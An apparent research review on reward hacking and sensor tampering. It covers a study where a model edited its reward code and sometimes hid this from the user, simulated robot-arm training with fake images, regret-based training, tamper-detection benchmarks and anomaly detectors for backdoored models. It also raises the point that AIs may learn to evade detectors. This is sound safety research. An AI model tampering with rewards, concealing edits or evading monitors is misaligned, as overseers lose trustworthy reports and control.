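People soon disagreed about what the transcripts meant. The supposed reward code gave everything the same negative score, and in many cases the model seemed to take this for a mistake. It said it would repair the code, and often told the user what it had done. One reader reviewed 25 cases and judged that the model had a bad motive in 14, including 6 where it also hid the change from the user. Critics argued that the scenario was so odd that even a well-meaning assistant might have edited the file.

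The researchers replied that the model had been asked only to report the number of training steps so far, so it should not have touched the reward code at all. They agreed that the paper should have said more about the transcripts, and added that some looked malicious, some benign and some confused. If only a quarter of the cases counted, the rate would still be about 0.03%, ten times the upper estimate for the helpful model. The criticism therefore affects conclusions about the model's motives more than the finding that the earlier training made a difference.

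The study is only indirect evidence about accurate rewards. Its comparison model hadn't practised the same tasks with correct scores, so the experiment can't separate the effect of flawed rewards from the effect of practising those tasks. Anthropic also told the models that they were in training and gave them private space for planning. The models were from the Claude 2 generation, which is far behind current ones, so the low rates are weak evidence about today's systems.

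### Could varied tasks produce reward-seeking?

If flawed rewards aren't the only cause of reward-seeking, the variety of the tasks might be another. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay with a simple mathematical model, explores this possibility. On each kind of task, the AI's expected reward is

p · s + (1 − p) · l,

where p is the probability that it reasons about its reward, s is its average reward when it does, and l is its average reward when it relies on skills specific to that task. Making p larger raises the expected reward only if s is greater than l.

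The outcome then depends on whether p, the probability that the model reasons about reward, grows large before task-specific skill catches up. Suppose reasoning about reward earns 0.6 at first and task-specific skill earns 0.3. Each increase of 0.1 in p adds 0.03 to the expected reward, so training favours reasoning about reward. But task-specific skill also improves with practice. Once both approaches earn 1, increasing p no longer raises the expected reward, even if p is still tiny.

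Training on a wider variety of tasks can make an AI more likely to learn to reason about reward than to rely on task-specific skills. If reasoning about reward on one task makes the AI better at it on others, while task-specific skills don't transfer, each new task speeds up the learning of reward reasoning more. In the essay's simulations, an AI that rarely reasoned about reward at the start needed more kinds of task before such reasoning became dominant. With both axes on logarithmic scales, the number of kinds needed fell roughly in a straight line as the initial frequency of reward reasoning rose.

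Like Cohen's argument about unfamiliar video games, this one doesn't require the rewards to be wrong, but it is still only a hypothesis. The main result follows from assuming that reasoning about reward helps at first and transfers at least as well as other skills. Other general abilities could have the same advantages. A commenter pointed out that arithmetic transfers widely, and careful reading of instructions might too. The model also assumes that an AI that reasons about reward gains nothing from getting better at a task directly, which the author admits is probably unrealistic. The author advises against taking the details seriously and proposes measuring the model's quantities in small language models.

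### What the models had already read

The race also depends on the starting value of p, which comes from what the model learned before reinforcement learning. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* makes the same point with another simple model, in which the strategies an AI tries first can determine which one it ends up with.

Language models get those first strategies largely from text. Books, code and research papers describe graders, rewards and ways of cheating on tests, so a model can have the idea of pleasing a grader before it has earned any reward. In the o3 experiment, changing what the invented documents claimed about the grader was enough to change how often the late snapshot broke its promise.

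Text can't explain the whole trend, because the early and late snapshots shared the same pretraining and received matching documents. Something in the reinforcement learning made the later snapshot more responsive to the grader. But the reinforcement learning may have strengthened an idea the model got from text, and the same rewards might have had a different effect on a model never exposed to it.

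Adding the right text does not reliably fix the problem either. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained models on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. They hoped that a model that later learned to hack would not conclude that it was a bad actor in general. The documents did not prevent this wider misalignment.

The best evidence for accurate reward comes from the loophole benchmark. Its models all shared the same pretraining, so the comparison controls for the text they learned from, but it covers only a small model that almost never tried to cheat to begin with. A larger model that has read about graders and can reason about its own training may start with a much higher p, as may a robot arm's policy if it is built on a pretrained language model.

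## How could training favour goals about the world, and how could one test for them?

In a simulator, designers can put a picture of a full bin within the arm's reach, let the arm slide it under the camera, and still compute the reward from the block's coordinates. On a real workbench, there are no coordinates to correct the classifier, so a picture that fools it earns full reward. The simulator is therefore the natural place to train an arm on cases where a convincing image earns nothing unless the block is in the bin.

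### Fakes that earn nothing

*REALab* lets agents interfere with their feedback and uses the true reward only to score them, to imitate situations where nobody can train on the true reward. To encourage a goal about the world, one would also leave the sensors open to interference but train on the true reward.

The mildest option is to vary the sensors. Designers can change the light, the camera angle and the colour of the blocks until no fixed patch of the image always goes with a full bin, which strengthens the compactness argument for a goal about the block. In an encouraging CoinRun example from *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent trained with coins that could appear anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level learned to collect them anywhere in the level. But varying the light or angle is limited because the image still always matches what is in the bin.

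Training can favour goals about the world by corrupting the sensor. The simulator can slide a picture of a full bin under the camera while the arm is still carrying the block. The arm earns 0 if it stops as soon as the image shows a full bin, and 1 if it remembers the block and keeps going. The arm learns from this episode without trying the picture itself, which also avoids the exploration problem.

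The arm needs some clue that the image is false. Suppose an episode opens with an image of a full bin, and a share f of such images are fake. Stopping at once earns a reward of 1 if the bin is full and 0 if it isn't. Checking under the camera first, then doing any remaining work, earns 0.9 either way because of the delay. Stopping earns 1 − f on average, so checking earns more only if f is above 0.1. If fakes are rarer than that, true-state reward trains the arm to stop without checking.

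Designers can also give the arm many ways to tamper, such as turning the camera, taping over the lens, switching off the lamp or putting a painted decoy in the bin, and reward none of them. A habit of avoiding every kind of fake may be easier to learn than a goal about the block when there are only two kinds, but if there are fifty, a goal about the block could replace a long list of things to avoid.

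Image models provide a rough analogue. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) studied spurious correlations, features that often accompany an answer without determining it. It trained two vision-language models on growing shares of misleading examples and tested them on kinds of spurious correlation absent from the training set. Accuracy on the new kinds rose, but accuracy on ordinary examples fell. An arm trained on many fakes might similarly do worse in ordinary cases, by repeatedly checking a bin that really is full.

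For the same reason, designers should keep some kinds of tampering entirely out of training and use them only for testing. If an arm has already learned to avoid photographs, a new photograph of the bin is a weak test, and it would be better to use a mirror that shows the camera a different, full bin.

Outside the simulator, designers may have examples of odd situations but no reliable scores for them. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that learned from an ambiguous goal in the game of that name and extended it correctly to new situations. This suggests that unscored examples might also help on the workbench, although a coin and a wall are much easier to tell apart than a full bin and a good picture of one.

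### A signal that marks fakes and then disappears

Arbital turns its example of an apricot on a plate into a toy problem, which nobody had tested when the page was written. Hidden variables E₁ to Eₙ describe the environment, and E₁ is 1 when there is an apricot on the plate. The agent receives a percept S, such as a camera image, and a reward signal R, and it chooses an action A. The percept depends on the environment, the reward depends on the environment and the action, and so does the environment's next state. The training then goes as follows:

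1. Restrict the agent's actions to a narrow range, for example by clipping every number it outputs to between 0 and 0.5. Within this range only the variables E₁ to Eₘ can change. The rest stay at zero, and R equals E₁.
2. Widen the range so that the agent can change some of the other variables. Some of these changes produce reward while E₁ is 0, and they are easier than getting an apricot.
3. Widen the range repeatedly, adding a new and easier way to fake success each time. During these rounds, give the agent an extra signal Q that means "that was a fake way of obtaining R".
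4. Change the learning algorithm, switch off Q and widen the range again. The method has worked if the agent uses its new abilities to get more apricots and ignores the new fakes.

Arbital rules out some easy solutions. The agent has to get better at its intended goal as its range widens, so switching off learning doesn't count. It must also become able to interfere with the percept S, and at some point with Q as well. Otherwise it could learn to rely on a signal that happens to be safe in the toy problem but wouldn't be in reality.

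For the block arm, E₁ is the block being in the bin. In the first phase, the trainers might keep the gripper within 40 centimetres of the bin, out of reach of the picture at 50 centimetres, the camera mount at 70 and the lamp switch at 90. They would then extend the arm's reach in steps, with Q on for the picture and the mount but off for the lamp.

A simulator can supply Q by comparing the camera check with the coordinate check. If the trainers give a reward of R(1 − Q), and the camera check never misses a real success, that reward equals E₁. The third step is then ordinary training on true-state reward with fakes available. Once Q is switched off, only the camera check remains, and an arm that kept learning from it in the usual way would earn reward for every new fake. The result therefore depends heavily on the changed algorithm in the fourth step, which Arbital doesn't specify. That algorithm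 could, for example, use a reward computed from the agent's beliefs.

In a remark added to the page, Eliezer Yudkowsky says he thinks this approach is closer than its alternatives to something people could try, but worries that it may only teach an agent not to interfere with its own signals. If somebody else started interfering with the reward button, he would be more hopeful about an agent whose training had identified the apricot as the cause of its percepts. Such training would identify E₁ while the AI is passive, then keep the AI aimed at E₁ as its range of action grows. He allows that, in the most optimistic case, an agent might learn to avoid tampering by learning to identify the cause.

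### Why rare fakes need extra weight

Even with unpaid fakes in the simulator, training may not correct the arm if they are rare. Averaging multiplies each mistake by how often it occurs, so the observation-directed arm in the earlier example lost only 0.0008 when one episode in a thousand offered a picture. Minimax-regret training, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe it, removes this multiplication. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is

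G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ), with the maximum over all policies π′,

where V is the expected return. An adversary picks the mix of levels that gives the current policy the most regret, and training tries to make this worst case as small as possible.

In a level with a picture, an honest arm averages 0.8 and the observation-directed arm earns 0, which gives the observation-directed arm a regret of 0.8. An adversary can choose that level every time. If training stops within 0.01 of the best possible value, the observation-directed arm passes on average reward but fails badly on worst-case regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its return is within ε of optimal on any mix of the available levels, even one containing only distinguishing levels.

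Maximizing worst-case reward would not work as well. The adversary could bolt the block to the table, so that every policy earned 0 and the agent learned nothing. No policy could do better in that level, so regret is also 0, and an adversary that maximizes regret gains nothing by choosing it. When adversaries minimized reward in the cheese game, about 80% of the stored levels were unsolvable under most training mixes, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. The resulting agents did badly even on levels where the two goals agreed.

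The practical algorithms only approximate the theory. One stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and replays them. A more advanced one, ACCEL, also edits stored levels to make similar ones. In the cheese game, ordinary training needed about 10% distinguishing levels, while all the regret-based methods worked with 1% and some with less. When the researchers also gave ACCEL the exact best return for each level, it worked in all three maze games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tried, down to one in 100,000.

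Ordinary training didn't catch up when it ran for longer. In a game where the cheese usually sat on a dish, it did worse at the lowest shares after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

Outside small mazes, researchers usually can't compute the exact best return, so they estimate regret by subtracting the current policy's average return on a level from the highest return achieved there during training. In Keys and Chests, agents rarely achieved a high return on distinguishing levels by chance, so the adversary relied on misleading estimates, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. The same could happen with an arm that always used the picture. Its best recorded return and current return on that level would both be 0, so its estimated regret would also be 0.

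*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different estimate of regret that better identifies challenging levels. Combined with their new way of generating levels, it consistently beat existing methods, especially in larger environments. They aimed to improve performance in unfamiliar levels generally, so the result doesn't show that the estimate would find levels that separate two goals.

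The adversary also can't replay a kind of level that never appears. A version of ACCEL that could move the cheese when editing levels avoided the wrong goal even when the original mix had no levels that distinguished it from the intended one. For the arm, the level editor would need to be able to put pictures, tape and mirrors within reach.

Partial observation weakens the guarantee. For the arm that starts with the image of a full bin, always checking has a regret of 0.1 if the bin is full and 0 if the image is fake, while always stopping has a regret of 0 if the bin is full and 0.9 if the image is fake. Checking 90% of the time gives a regret of 0.09 in both cases, and no policy can guarantee a lower regret without more information. If every bin after deployment is full, the guarantee allows the arm to fall 0.09 further short of the best return than it would if the arm could see the whole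 state.

The method also assumes a reliable reward in the levels that distinguish the two goals, which true-state reward provides. If the camera check were the reward instead, the arm could get a return of 1 in a level with a picture but only 0.8 by acting honestly, so honesty would have a regret of 0.2. The adversary would then keep presenting levels with pictures until the arm learned to use them.

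### Detecting fakes without the true state

On the workbench, a detector that recognizes tampering could partly replace the coordinate check. Detecting tampering matters because, as Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explains, any system that chooses actions whose predicted results look good may corrupt the sensors if that is easier than succeeding.

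*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* divides its examples into a trusted set, where every measurement is correct, and an untrusted set, where some apparent successes are fake and the detector's designers don't know which. In one of its four datasets, each example is a short computer program in which a protector and a robber act on a vault that contains a diamond. Three measurements check the vault's shine, hardness and printed contents. In one fake, the robber takes the diamond, a rock passes the hardness check, and altered code returns the right answers for the other two checks.

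Researchers score a detector by the probability that it ranks a random real success above a random fake, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Four techniques beat simple baselines on the diamond programs. On a set of stories about an AI that must make a profit and may deceive its auditors, the best technique helped but was far from perfect. In judging whether a program that passes its tests is correct, no technique closed much of the gap to a detector trained on the true answers. The researchers constructed the fakes themselves instead of training an AI to tamper.

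Two features of tampering might make it easier to detect than other mistakes, according to *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*. Failed attempts can leave evidence, such as a vault that passes the hardness check but not the other two. Also, when all the measurements agree in a fake, they do so for a different reason than in a real success. The best technique on the stories uses the first feature by training a probe to recognize cases where measurements conflict. A simulator could produce many such cases for the arm, for example with a picture that covers only half of the camera's view.

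Newer detectors look for outputs that a network produces in an unusual way. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, found that their detectors worked well on some tasks but that none was effective across all models and tasks.

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, had more success with a method that slightly changes the network's weights many times, each time recording the network's error on trusted examples and on the output under test. If the network handles both in the same way, the two errors tend to rise and fall together, so a weak correlation suggests something unusual. On language models with backdoors (hidden triggers for planted behaviour), the method consistently scored 0.98 or higher.

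A backdoor is easier to detect than the picture in one respect. The image classifier may process a perfect picture of a full bin exactly as it processes a full bin, so a detector would find nothing odd in its inner workings. The detector would have to examine a network that has information about how the image came about, such as a policy that received observations of the picture sliding into place.

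In the comments on the weak-to-strong post, one reader objects that penalizing detected tampering during training also teaches an AI to avoid detection, and that a smart enough AI will eventually do that instead of giving up tampering. The reply is that the AI's internals may differ so clearly between tampering and honest success that a fixed detector keeps working. Another reader, citing Turner, expects that an AI first rewarded for the desired behaviour won't switch to tampering directly with its reward. The response is that reinforcement learning powerful enough to find creative strategies will probably find tampering too, and that tampering will often be rewarded.

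In the one-number model of the learning arm, a good start delayed tampering but did not remove the incentive, which supports this response. A detector is safer when used to test a frozen policy, because the policy cannot adapt to it.

### What a simulator leaves out

A simulator contains only the tampering that its physics allows, and designers tend to include only the kinds they have thought of. Holding out some kinds for the final test helps less than it seems to, because the same people thought of those too. They can reduce the problem by simulating the camera as an ordinary object with a mount, a cable and a lens, instead of listing the permitted kinds of tampering. REALab did this with its reward blocks, which obey the same physics as everything else in the simulation. A simulated arm might then tamper in ways that nobody planned, such as blocking the lens with its elbow, but it still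 couldn't exploit a software fault that exists only in the real camera.

A capable agent may also recognize the simulator. If its goal is reward and it believes that coordinates determine the reward there, it will ignore every fake and pass every test. A small network that has only ever seen a simulated table avoids this problem because it has no other setting to distinguish from the simulator. Hiding clues about the test can also leave an agent unsure of its task, as the bare gridworld prompts of Çağatan and Zhao show. In the boat race, Qwen3-235B-Instruct had a hidden score of about −9 with such a prompt and about 22 when the prompt told it to complete laps, so much of its apparent failure came from not knowing the task. An experiment on tampering should therefore make the task clear and hide only the fact that it is a test.

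Simulated objects also differ from real ones. In the simulator, "in the bin" means that three coordinates fall inside a box, and a picture is a flat rectangle. On the workbench, a block may rest on other rubbish above the rim, and a photograph may curl and reflect the lamp. An arm's goal about simulated blocks could extend to real ones in an unexpected way, or the arm could avoid simulated pictures but fail to recognize a real photograph. Part of the final test should therefore use real equipment. Scales under the bin or motion-capture markers would be expensive for millions of training episodes but affordable for a few hundred trials of an arm that is no longer being trained. They should be placed where the arm can't reach them.

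### Four ways to train the arm

A decisive experiment would train otherwise identical models under four conditions, using each of two reward sources with and without tampering during training.

| Reward in training | No way to tamper | Ways to tamper available |
|---|---|---|
| True state | The ordinary simulator; the main case | Fakes earn nothing |
| Camera check | Should match the arm above | Fakes earn full reward |

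The two arms in the middle column should end up identical. Any difference between them means that the camera check made mistakes, so the camera-trained arm serves as a test of the apparatus. The arm rewarded for fakes shows whether this kind of network can learn to tamper at all. Comparing the two arms trained on the true state shows what effect unrewarded fakes have.

All the arms should have memory and a view of the whole table, so they can see how an image came about. They should also go through the same initial training in predicting images, including how the image changes when a picture or a mirror moves in front of the camera. Otherwise an arm may ignore the mirror because it doesn't know what the mirror does. This stage should involve no reward, so that it shows the arms how to fake an image without teaching them whether to do it.

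The researchers would then freeze every arm and offer it kinds of tampering that never appeared during its reward training, including some that appeared in the prediction stage and some that appeared nowhere. They would score both the block's true position and the camera's reading, as Leike and colleagues did with their hidden performance function. Before this test, they should check that the arms succeed about equally often when no fake is available.

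One arm per condition would not be enough, given how much the random seed changed the maze agents' preferences. If none of 20 arms tampers, the true share of seeds that produce a tampering arm could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With 100 arms, that upper limit falls to about 3%. Brown and Young trained more than 100 agents, so an experiment of this size is feasible in simple worlds.

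Camera Dropbox would be an easy place to start, because Farquhar and colleagues already defined both rewards. The observed reward gives 1 for each box the agent pushes into the hole. The ideal reward gives 1 for the first box and subtracts 1 for each later one. Both subtract 0.01 per step. Blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes yields 2 under the observed reward and 0 under the ideal one, before the step penalty. Training on the ideal reward would provide the condition in which fakes get no reward. Researchers would have to add ways to tamper other than blocking the camera, and limit the agent to what its sensors show.

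### When somebody else corrupts the camera

An arm that refuses every new fake might have a goal about the block, or a goal about the image plus a learned aversion to interfering with cameras. Yudkowsky's example of the reward button suggests a way to tell which. While the frozen arm watches, a second arm slides the picture of a full bin under the camera, with the block still on the table.

The reverse case is also useful. The arm puts the block in the bin, and the second arm then covers the camera with a picture of an empty one. The stories in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* include a similar twist, in which someone else tampers with the measurements to make it seem that the AI missed its target. The candidates predict different behaviour across these tests:

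| What the arm learned | It can fake a full bin in a new way | Another arm fakes a full bin | Another arm fakes an empty bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| World-directed goal | Moves the block | Moves the block or clears the camera | Leaves the block in the bin |
| Observation-directed goal | Fakes it, if that is easier | Stops | Clears the camera or handles the block again |
| Observation-directed goal with an aversion to tampering | Moves the block, if the aversion covers the new method | Stops | Handles the block again |
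| Reward-directed goal, believing that coordinates set the reward | Moves the block | Moves the block or clears the camera | Leaves the block in the bin |
| Reward-directed goal, believing that the camera sets the reward | Fakes it, if that is easier | Stops | Clears the camera or handles the block again |
| Bundle of habits | Varies with how familiar the objects look | Probably stops | Probably looks for a block |

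The second arm's tricks can serve as this control only if training excludes them. But corrupting the camera from outside during training is also one of the better ways to encourage a world-directed goal, so researchers would need an extra group to study it. That group could train with corruption by others and get its own chances to tamper only in the frozen test. If each kind of training carried over to the other test, a narrow aversion would be a poor explanation for both results.

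No column distinguishes a world-directed arm from a reward-directed arm that believes coordinates set its reward. For a policy built on a pretrained language model, researchers could give two copies opposite beliefs about the reward source, as Højmark and colleagues did with graders. If the policy were world-directed, both copies would move the block. If it were reward-directed, the copy that believed the camera set its reward would fake the image.
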